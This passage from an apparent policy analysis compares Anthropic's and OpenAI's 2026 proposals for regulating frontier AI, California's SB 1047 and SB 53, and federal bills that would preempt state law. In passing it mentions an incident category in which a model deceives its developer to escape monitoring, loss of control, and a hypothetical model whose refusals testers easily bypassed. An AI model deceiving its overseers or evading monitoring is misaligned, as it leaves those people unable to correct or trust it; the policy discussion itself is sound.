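In September Amodei considered two ways of slowing the whole industry. A government could limit the computing power that developers use to make models more capable, or it could stop models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. This approach resembles a frontier safety framework, but an agency would enforce it. Parekh says that thresholds combined with a power to block training would be close to a licence to train.

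Lifland would rather cap computing power. Officials can count operations, but they would have to argue with each developer about whether its safeguards were good enough. A cap is cruder, however, because it slows a careful company as much as a careless one. Better algorithms can also produce a more capable model within the same cap.

Some critics think Amodei's regulator would still be too weak. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China allows, so it would probably require an international agreement. To address the worry about China, Amodei would combine the domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on Chinese access to data centres abroad and better protection against theft. Those measures could lengthen America's lead, but probably not by as much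 as Lifland thinks necessary. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Amodei has to believe careful operation is enough, since otherwise he could not justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to raise its standards.

#### OpenAI's shared limits

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

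OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text, and it is lower when the model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. It takes little compute to measure and is fairly objective, but it is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. A company could make a model much better at hacking by giving it better tools or training it further as an agent, without improving its perplexity. OpenAI would base the first threshold instead on whether people can still monitor what models do.

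Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's November proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In June, OpenAI had written that no single company should decide the pace of AI, and that governments should do so democratically. The November proposal calls for companies to give up more than the June one did, but it provides less enforcement. OpenAI argues for shared rules on the grounds that cautious developers would otherwise fall behind, which suggests that somebody would need to enforce those rules.

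### A failed test and an unfinished one

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can guide someone with basic training through the hardest steps of making a known pathogen, and testers have found an easy way around its refusals.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would report the danger and recommend better safeguards, but the developer could still release the model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's finding and its own response, and could face lawsuits if someone used the model to cause severe harm. This would put considerable pressure on developers, because few companies would want to sell a product after publishing a government finding that it helps terrorists. OpenAI's argument against a single gatekeeper is also reasonable while the science of testing is young, since one agency's mistake could keep a useful model from everyone.

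Fatima Faisal Khan, who examined the plan provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks disclosure and liability would work for most of what the plan covers. Khan finds them weakest for catastrophes, because a court case after a biological attack cannot undo the attack. A developer confident in its own judgement, or afraid of a rival's launch, might release a model and turn out to be wrong.

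The failed test would not by itself break the rules in Anthropic's framework, which concern the risk that remains after safeguards. The developer could repair the safeguards and release the model. If it released the model without repairing them, and the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could seek a fine, forbid the company's next release or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the released model. But if the developer and the evaluator both judged the risk acceptable, an agency that could not act on its own assessment would have to accept their view even if its own biologists disagreed, which is when the evaluator's independence would matter most.

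Amodei's November principles would let the government block the release in advance and stop the company from using the model internally. He wants a clear administrative process to prevent what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements given the current state of the science. OpenAI's inconclusive biology tests of ChatGPT agent support his doubt. Real results would often be less clear than the one in this example, so a cautious agency and a permissive one could reach different decisions and both defend them.

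If a developer submits its model on time and the evaluators miss their deadline, OpenAI would let the developer release it without penalty, even if CAISI were late because it lacked staff or computers. In a hypothetical case, the law gives CAISI 45 days and it has enough people for three evaluations in that time. If five developers submitted models in the same week, two models would reach the public before CAISI had finished evaluating them. Congress could cut CAISI's budget and so weaken the rule further without amending it. Khan argues more generally that the rule constrains developers least when CAISI is busiest. A model released before its evaluation is finished might come with no public warning, unlike the failed model in the earlier example.

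OpenAI also proposes banning federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation. Read literally, the ban would exclude a model whose evaluation is unfinished but allow one that completed its evaluation and failed.

Anthropic's framework holds the developer responsible for a late test. If a required evaluation is missing, or the evaluator had too little time, the agency can treat this as a violation. Developers would have good reason to hand over models early and answer questions promptly, but they could also be penalized for delays they did not cause, especially while qualified evaluators are scarce. An untested model might still reach the public, since the framework does not require developers to wait for the evaluator before each release. A ban on further releases would hurt the company, but the untested model could stay on sale in the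 meantime.

A law that let an agency block releases in advance would need its own rule for late tests. If a model had to wait indefinitely after the agency missed a deadline, a slow or hostile agency could keep it off the market without giving a reason. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of OpenAI's automatic permission. In the invented example, another 45 days would be enough for CAISI to test the remaining two models, and the developers would know the longest they might have to wait. This seems better than either automatic permission or an indefinite wait, provided that Congress also pays for enough staff that the agency doesn't need an extension every time.

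### What the laws would need in order to work

OpenAI's blueprint does not define "severe risk," its term for the dangers that companies must evaluate and employees may report. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm to people is severe only when it kills or gravely injures thousands. California's law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A warning that a model could help kill 200 people would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's, so the choice of definition would affect which employees are protected. OpenAI wants federal law to build on the state laws, so Congress might copy California's definition, as Anthropic recommends.

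Khan expects similar trouble with "critical safety incident", the event that a company must report. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, and four years later officials still had no settled definition of a reportable attack. Anthropic's more specific definition covers the theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes injury or death, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. But its test for deception includes "materially increased" risk, and lawyers could still dispute what that means.

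Both companies' reporting rules work badly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Khan notes that a developer cannot observe incidents after releasing the weights. Anthropic's emergency remedy also works badly for these models, because a government cannot easily restrict access to a file that thousands of people have already copied.

Khan worries more about timing than about any single definition. OpenAI's plan specifies the quick structural changes, above all displacing state laws, in much more detail than the slow work of building test methods and training assessors. If Congress enacted the quick parts first, companies could be free of a working state law several years before the federal evaluator was ready. Anthropic's plan largely avoids this gap because state laws would stay in force until Congress passed something at least as strong. It has a smaller timing problem,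 because developers would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, and Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature supply of evaluators.

Khan also questions whether the assessors need to be private. The federal government uses private assessors to check cloud computing services because there are too many for officials to inspect. There are only about five frontier developers, so CAISI could do the work itself, perhaps sooner, and would not depend on the companies for fees. It could also use classified information about weapons more easily. The number of assessments will grow as companies produce more versions and more internal models, so Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private assessors might be reasonable.

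A government evaluator may struggle to hire qualified staff without conflicts of interest. A draft House bill implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects salaries to be a tighter constraint than computing power, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. Most people with the right experience have worked for a frontier developer and may want to work for one again. OpenAI proposes bringing them into government temporarily, but does not propose the cooling-off periods or conflict-of-interest rules that Khan thinks this requires. Anthropic suggests cooling-off periods for independent evaluators.

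The two plans also differ on who would notice if a company left something out of its public reports. OpenAI would let a developer write its own safety framework, report on its own tests and decide what to redact. The annual auditor would check whether the company had followed the framework, not whether its reports were complete. Khan recommends giving a regulator the unredacted version in confidence. Anthropic would give it to the independent evaluator, who could say publicly that a redaction was unjustified but could not overrule it.

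Khan calls the narrow meaning of "safety" the most consequential framing choice in OpenAI's document. It leaves out everyday harms such as discrimination and fraud, which drive most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on companies that sell products. Khan considers the choice defensible, because the list includes the worst outcomes, and also convenient for OpenAI, because it moves much of the burden to the government. A short list should be easier for a new agency to manage, but the agency would start with some of the hardest problems in the field, since nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's list is just as narrow and includes both of those risks.

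OpenAI proposes that CAISI work with frontier developers, academic researchers, national security agencies and foreign partners to determine how to measure self-improvement. The developers would also supply their own measurements. Some developer involvement is unavoidable because the companies have the models and most of the experts. But Khan thinks the choice of method is a more lasting source of influence than the statute, because it determines what counts as dangerous. For example, a company whose models did nine-tenths of the work would score low on a benchmark that counted only research done with no human help. A fully independent agency could apply that benchmark and still miss most of what Congress had asked it to watch. Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content.

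## How company proposals reach legislation

Congress has not enacted either of the plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June 2026. But the state laws that both plans build on already require published safety frameworks, which the companies first devised for themselves. This is partly due to agenda-setting, which means influence over which problems lawmakers take up and which solutions they consider.

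A company that sets the agenda can oppose a bill, lose, and still be regulated under categories it drew up itself. This happens because legislators and lobbyists mostly amend the first workable text. A senator who thinks 15 days is too long to wait for an incident report can propose three, but one who would rather regulate hiring software than catastrophes needs a different bill and probably different allies. In interviews that Kevin Wei and colleagues conducted with AI policy experts, agenda-setting came up more often than any other channel of industry influence.

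### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how ideas reach the government's agenda in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three mostly independent streams. Problems are conditions that people come to think a government should change, often after an accident or an alarming statistic. Policies are proposals that specialists draft and revise, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them. Politics includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

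When the streams meet, a policy window opens, usually for a short time. A proposal that is ready can pass during that time, even ahead of a better one that needs another year of work and may come too late. Kingdon also noticed that solutions often exist before the problems they end up solving, because advocates keep them ready and attach them to whatever is worrying officials.

Frontier developers have a strong influence on the problem and policy streams. Their warnings and accidents help define the problem, and a practice that several companies already follow looks more feasible than an untried scheme. They have less control over politics. In California, for example, Governor Newsom closed one policy window in September 2024 and helped open another within a year.

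### From company policy to law

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic developed its 2023 framework with METR, which published a more general version later the same month. Holden Karnofsky then called the underlying idea "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place. He argued that people who disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive could still agree on such a rule. He also thought that voluntary adoption could provide a prototype for regulation, so at least one prominent supporter hoped early on that the format would become law.

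Five legal texts have since used it, although Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The EU code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

| Text | What the company must write | What lawmakers or officials added |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | A safety protocol, with tests | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk; compulsory outside audits |
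| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | A framework with tiers of risk based on capabilities | Harmful manipulation as a further risk; at least one tier beyond any current model; reports within two days of the worst damage to infrastructure |
| SB 53, California (September 2025) | A published framework | Fines of up to $1 million; incident reports within 15 days; regular summaries of the risks from internal models |
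| RAISE Act, New York (December 2025) | Much the same as California | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations; filings on who owns the company |
| SB 315, Illinois (July 2026) | Much the same as California | New York's additions, plus independent audits |

Zhang and colleagues describe the New York and California laws as nearly identically worded. The Future of Privacy Forum lists differences mostly in deadlines, fines and filings, as one would expect once a text has set the categories. Newsom encouraged the copying by presenting SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

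The Illinois audits are a more substantial addition, and they did not begin as an amendment to California's law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) noted that New York and Illinois were both considering bills with annual outside audits in June 2025, before SB 53 took its final form. Only Illinois kept the audits.

The companies' strictest promise, made in Seoul, was not to release a model with intolerable risks. None of the three state laws made this a general duty, though SB 1047 would have come close. SB 53 only holds a large developer to its own framework, so the developer has to pause only if it promised to in that framework.

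In December 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that it cited collective action problems, meaning that one company stopping alone does little to make the world safer.

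The change was public, so Anthropic's claim about the law was literally correct. But the law may not cover the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the promise, because Anthropic had described that policy as voluntary and had written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California. California's law made it harder for developers to hide how cautious they were, but it did not require a minimum level of caution.

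### SB 1047 and its opponents

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. No developer sponsored the bill, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) told legislators that its main requirement, risk assessments, broadly matched procedures the companies "already claim to implement".

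The June 2024 version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, about ten times as many as any model at the time, and more than $100 million of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. A new Frontier Model Division, funded by developers' fees, would have accredited auditors and updated the thresholds. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. For the cheapest model the bill covered, that would have been about $10 million, ten times the largest fine for a violation of SB 53.

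OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill because it wanted Congress to regulate frontier models. It argued that national security agencies should handle biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with the federal government for the few people who understood them. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. This was consistent with its 2023 request for federal licensing, although Congress was not close to passing such a law.

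Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a report carried by ThePrint. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* lists Google as opposed unless the bill changed, and IBM as opposed outright. It adds that every major AI company was either lobbying against the bill or belonged to an association that was. But Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, publicly backed the bill.

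Investors spoke for smaller companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles", and the venture capital association NVCA (2024) wrote on behalf of start-ups. Very few start-ups could have spent $100 million on training a model. Their better argument was that other companies might withhold the models that start-ups build on. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California raised this possibility in a letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), and pointed out that Meta had already kept some systems out of Europe.

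The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called for a national approach and mentioned that many members of the business coalition behind it had signed the White House's voluntary commitments. The coalition thus used voluntary promises as an argument against a binding law. This is better evidence of an attempt to forestall a law than most such episodes provide, though it doesn't show that the argument changed any votes.

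By contrast, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

Anthropic took a position in between. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state acts against a company before anything has gone wrong. Wiener made extensive changes in August, which Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, describes from the point of view of a sponsor:

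- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and an existing state agency took over its most important work.
- The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" where they would previously have had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety.
- Developers had to publish their safety protocols, with redactions, where they would previously have sent them only to the state.

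Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the company's suggestions and the original, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this. The Nation (2024) reported that some safety advocates were disappointed because they had expected more support from a company that presented itself as cautious.

### The veto and the expert report

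Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a law based on evidence.

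California Governor Gavin Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead an expert report. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, after taking public comments, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). The report, which did not endorse any bill, summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators.

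None of the draft's reviewers is listed as working at a frontier developer. But they include Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed regulatory markets with Jack Clark, and Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 proposal had co-authors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ideas that developers had helped form could therefore reach the state through independent experts, without any lobbying.

### SB 53

The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, before it included the main duties on frontier developers. Wiener amended the bill that July to incorporate the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed the final bill exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

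SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, and reserves its heaviest duties for companies that also have large revenues. Newsom's complaint that size is a poor guide to danger therefore applies to SB 53 too, so it can hardly be the only reason he vetoed SB 1047. The duties changed much more than the threshold did. SB 53 doesn't ban the release of risky models, require audits or create a new regulator. The expert report recommended outside evaluation. SB 53 doesn't require it, but large developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

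Anthropic endorsed the bill. The other developers' positions are harder to establish. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists dozens of supporters, including unions and the University of California, and eight opponents. No frontier developer is on either list, and since Anthropic is missing, the lists are incomplete. The opponents included TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association, which had also opposed SB 1047 and had large AI companies as members. A company could leave public opposition to its trade association, so the absence of OpenAI, Google and Meta from the lists does not show that they accepted the bill.

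Chamber of Progress, another technology association, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and the paperwork impractical. The bill's sponsors responded by describing the requirements as minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. This argument made the bill easier to pass, but it also gave legislators a reason to ask for little more than the companies had already offered.

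### The case for early proposals

The argument that the public gains when companies propose rules early has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers know things about their models that regulators do not.
2. Waiting until regulators catch up is costly.
3. A practice that companies have already tried makes a better law than an untried one.
4. Therefore the public benefits when companies draft rules early.

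Anthropic told Newsom that AI companies were "currently better positioned than most other actors" to work out which practices prevent harm. This was probably true in 2024, because the companies had the models and employed most of the people who tested them. But governments partly choose how much expertise they have. Many critics want the state to hire its own experts, and the Frontier Model Division, which industry objections helped to remove, could have employed them. Under SB 53, California's Department of Justice expected to need eight more staff (lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and secretaries) at about $2 million a year. An office of that size could read a company's reports but not test its models in any depth.

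OpenAI's point that experts are scarce is a fair objection to creating fifty separate state agencies. It is a reason to have one strong federal evaluator rather than to leave the knowledge with the companies, and OpenAI later proposed strengthening CAISI.

The argument against waiting is easier to defend. Anthropic warned in August 2024 that serious misuse in cyberattacks or biology might be possible within one to three years, and less than two years later its own Mythos model had alarmed the White House over cyberattacks. However, Bommasani and colleagues stress that early choices about design and governance can shape a system for decades. If so, urgency is a reason both to pass a law soon and to worry about who writes it.

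Basing a law on a practice companies have already tried has one clear advantage, which is that legislators can see companies are able to comply. Anthropic confirmed this when it judged the burden of SB 1047 to be feasible. But a few years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the practice prevents them, because earlier models may have been too limited to cause one.

In 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that requiring companies to publish safety plans would not be enough, because they could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for departing from its plan, but not simply for having a poor one. The law, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, therefore only partly met a condition the company had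 called essential a year earlier.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that legislators should consult developers early and examine their practices, and someone else can still write the text. In California, advocacy groups sponsored the bill, scholars supplied the principles and companies provided a working example, which used most of what the companies knew without giving them control of the draft. A company's own draft is more useful where nobody else has produced a workable one, and legislators can still ask its critics what it leaves out.

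### Influence or coincidence?

A law may resemble a company's policy because legislators copied it or because both borrowed from another source, so the resemblance does not establish that the company influenced the law. The aviation and nuclear power industries, for example, wrote safety cases and incident reports long before AI companies did. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, warns that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture.

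Better evidence of a company's influence would be a change that the company requested, others resisted, and legislators then made. The August 2024 amendments come close. Anthropic had objected to the Frontier Model Division's guidance and to enforcement before harm. Wiener was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement entirely, but he then narrowed it and removed the division from the bill. Calvin says the changes also responded to academics, start-ups and open-source developers. The amendments are therefore good evidence that industry pressure worked, but weaker evidence of how much Anthropic contributed. Researchers could learn more by comparing successive drafts with each company's letters and looking for shared wording that appears nowhere else.

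SB 53's sponsors told legislators that the bill was in line with what companies had promised voluntarily. This is the most direct evidence that company practice helped shape the case for requiring safety frameworks. The bill passed despite opposition from industry associations, whose largest members had invented these documents.

China offers a comparison because its leading companies had no such practice. It began regulating public generative AI services in August 2023, a month before Anthropic published its policy. Its rules focus on content and require companies to register certain models and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues, who want China to require safety frameworks, note that none of the three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had published one. This fits the idea that lawmakers build on what their own companies already do, but China's political system differs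 from California's in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

### What companies tell agencies in writing

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before adopting the rule. Tran and colleagues used the resulting record to examine "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

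The researchers searched for federal notices about AI and kept 40 files from ten agencies, all of which had led to some government response. These files had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, among others, which left 2,664. Most of the short comments came from individuals, so the findings apply much more to organisations than to the general public. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining comments, more than any other group.

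A language model extracted the citations from each comment, and the researchers checked its accuracy against 107 documents they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter statistically, adjusting for comment length and for organisations that commented more than once.

In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Businesses mainly cited websites, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the legal argument to the associations.

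The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight commenters, 5 percent of the total, made 55 percent of the self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. Preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed, made up 64 percent of businesses' self-citations.

Businesses in general do not seem to overwhelm agencies with cited evidence, but the figures are weaker evidence about frontier developers, which are only a handful of the hundreds of businesses.

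Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the 40 files had not yet led to a regulation. The research they cite on other subjects is divided. Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors found that businesses had disproportionate influence over final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

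Agencies also ask for comments late in the process, usually after they have decided what the problem is and which remedies they want to hear about. A company could have influenced those decisions earlier through meetings, published frameworks or advice to officials, and the public file might not show it.

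## Federal law that overrides state law

Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are forms of federal preemption. The effect on safety depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. The first serious attempt at preemption, in 2025, would have put almost nothing in their place.

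### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. Amodei proposed one for AI safety in November 2026. A ceiling stops states from demanding more than federal law does. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would set one for several duties of frontier developers. A moratorium stops states from regulating but creates no federal rule. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

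For example, developers must report safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If Congress set a floor of 15 days, New York could keep its shorter deadline. If it set a ceiling of 15 days, developers in New York would have 12 more days to report. Under a moratorium, developers would have no deadline in any of the three states.

The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have acted as a ceiling on catastrophic risk by replacing state rules with federal ones. It would also have overridden AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft's safety duties included no obvious equivalent to that law, so on this subject it would have acted as a moratorium.

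### From the moratorium to the White House framework

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the 2025 moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". The moratorium spared only laws of general application, such as a fraud statute that applies whether or not the fraudster uses AI. The Senate voted 99–1 to drop it, but Republicans were circulating new language by November, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress had still passed nothing in December, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

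An executive order can direct government lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but it cannot cancel the law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since that December, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The argument is strongest against the president, because an agency's regulations can override state law if Congress has given the agency that power. The dispute over agencies therefore depends on what older statutes allow them to do.

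In its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, the White House (2026) asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and said states should not regulate AI development, because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers over data centres, and control over their own use of AI.

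The framework recommended that Congress not create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. It called for national security agencies to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, but it did not propose requiring developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents. On catastrophic risk, it was therefore closer to a moratorium than to a ceiling, though it made many proposals on other subjects.

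### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a 269-page text that offered much more in return for preemption. The draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed outside assessors. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have made CAISI permanent in law and given it $100 million a year for three years, after which its powers would have ended.

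In exchange, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years.

Sources disagreed about whether the draft would override even the best-known state laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that it would not override the Illinois law. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the Illinois, California and New York laws, but Roll Call found no distinction in the text between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper also thought the draft could displace all three laws, and this seems the better reading.

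Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI safety, expected courts to go further. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have had to work out its meaning from similar cases. In one, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law already governed. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models, even if the law never mentioned training.

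Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, along with parts of Colorado's AI law and some California privacy rules. DLA Piper was more confident that rules for commercial chatbots and AI companions would survive. Both readings are defensible, and companies and states might have spent much of the three years litigating which was right.

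The draft drew opposition from defenders of state law, who thought it displaced too much, and from parts of the industry, which objected to its requirements. The House Democrats' AI commission rejected it within hours, and two union presidents gave it a "hard no". On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, a technology trade group, liked much of the bill but disliked the audits. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

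### A narrower bill

The sponsors had asked for comments, and seven weeks later they introduced a considerably narrower bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill.

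| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years |
| Who must also hire a licensed assessor | The same developers | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over three years |
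| What states may not do | Enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Impose new duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who runs the system | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Expiry | After three years | None in the official summary |

The new thresholds would change which companies are covered. A developer that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years would be exempt from the main duties in the June draft but subject to those in the July bill. The change is sensible because a young company can train a dangerous model long before it has many customers.

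The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The bill would therefore limit federal officials as well as states, and could make it harder to repeat the sudden export controls that officials imposed on Anthropic in June.

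Bullock had called it a "very reasonable compromise" for Congress to displace state laws on catastrophic risk if it replaced each with a working federal equivalent. The July bill comes close to this. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets, and says the bill preserves laws that protect minors, laws of general application and rules on how people use AI. It also says that states may not impose "new" obligations. Lawyers could argue over whether "new" spares duties already in force, so Congress would do well to clarify this in the bill's text.

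Neither version was law by early December 2026, and nobody had formally introduced the full Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and it lists no further action as of September. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

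Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) thinks that Congress will want stricter rules but notes that a bill must survive a presidential veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

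### What the companies want

OpenAI's approach is called "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the main duties from the state frontier laws into a federal law that overrides them. This should add little to developers' costs, because they already comply with the California version. It would also give Congress a text that legislators have tested, if only briefly.

The sponsors in Congress were taking a similar approach. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. OpenAI published its blueprint two days before the draft appeared, after the sponsors had negotiated for months, so the blueprint is unlikely to explain why the two proposals are similar. OpenAI might still have made the same case to the sponsors privately before then.

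Reverse federalism could give a company's early choices lasting influence over regulation. If a federal law copied the state laws and overrode them, states could require no more than the safety framework, a format that developers devised for themselves. If that format proved inadequate, only Congress, which has yet to pass a frontier AI law, could fix it.

Amodei wants states to keep that power. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he writes that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He does not specify in that passage which areas might be exceptions. He had also campaigned publicly against the 2025 moratorium.

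Mowshowitz would allow only the narrowest preemption of state laws on frontier safety but would accept more for ordinary matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety. Congress may find it easier to do the opposite because, as Bullock points out, child safety laws have powerful supporters, who have little reason to give them up in exchange for rules about catastrophes.

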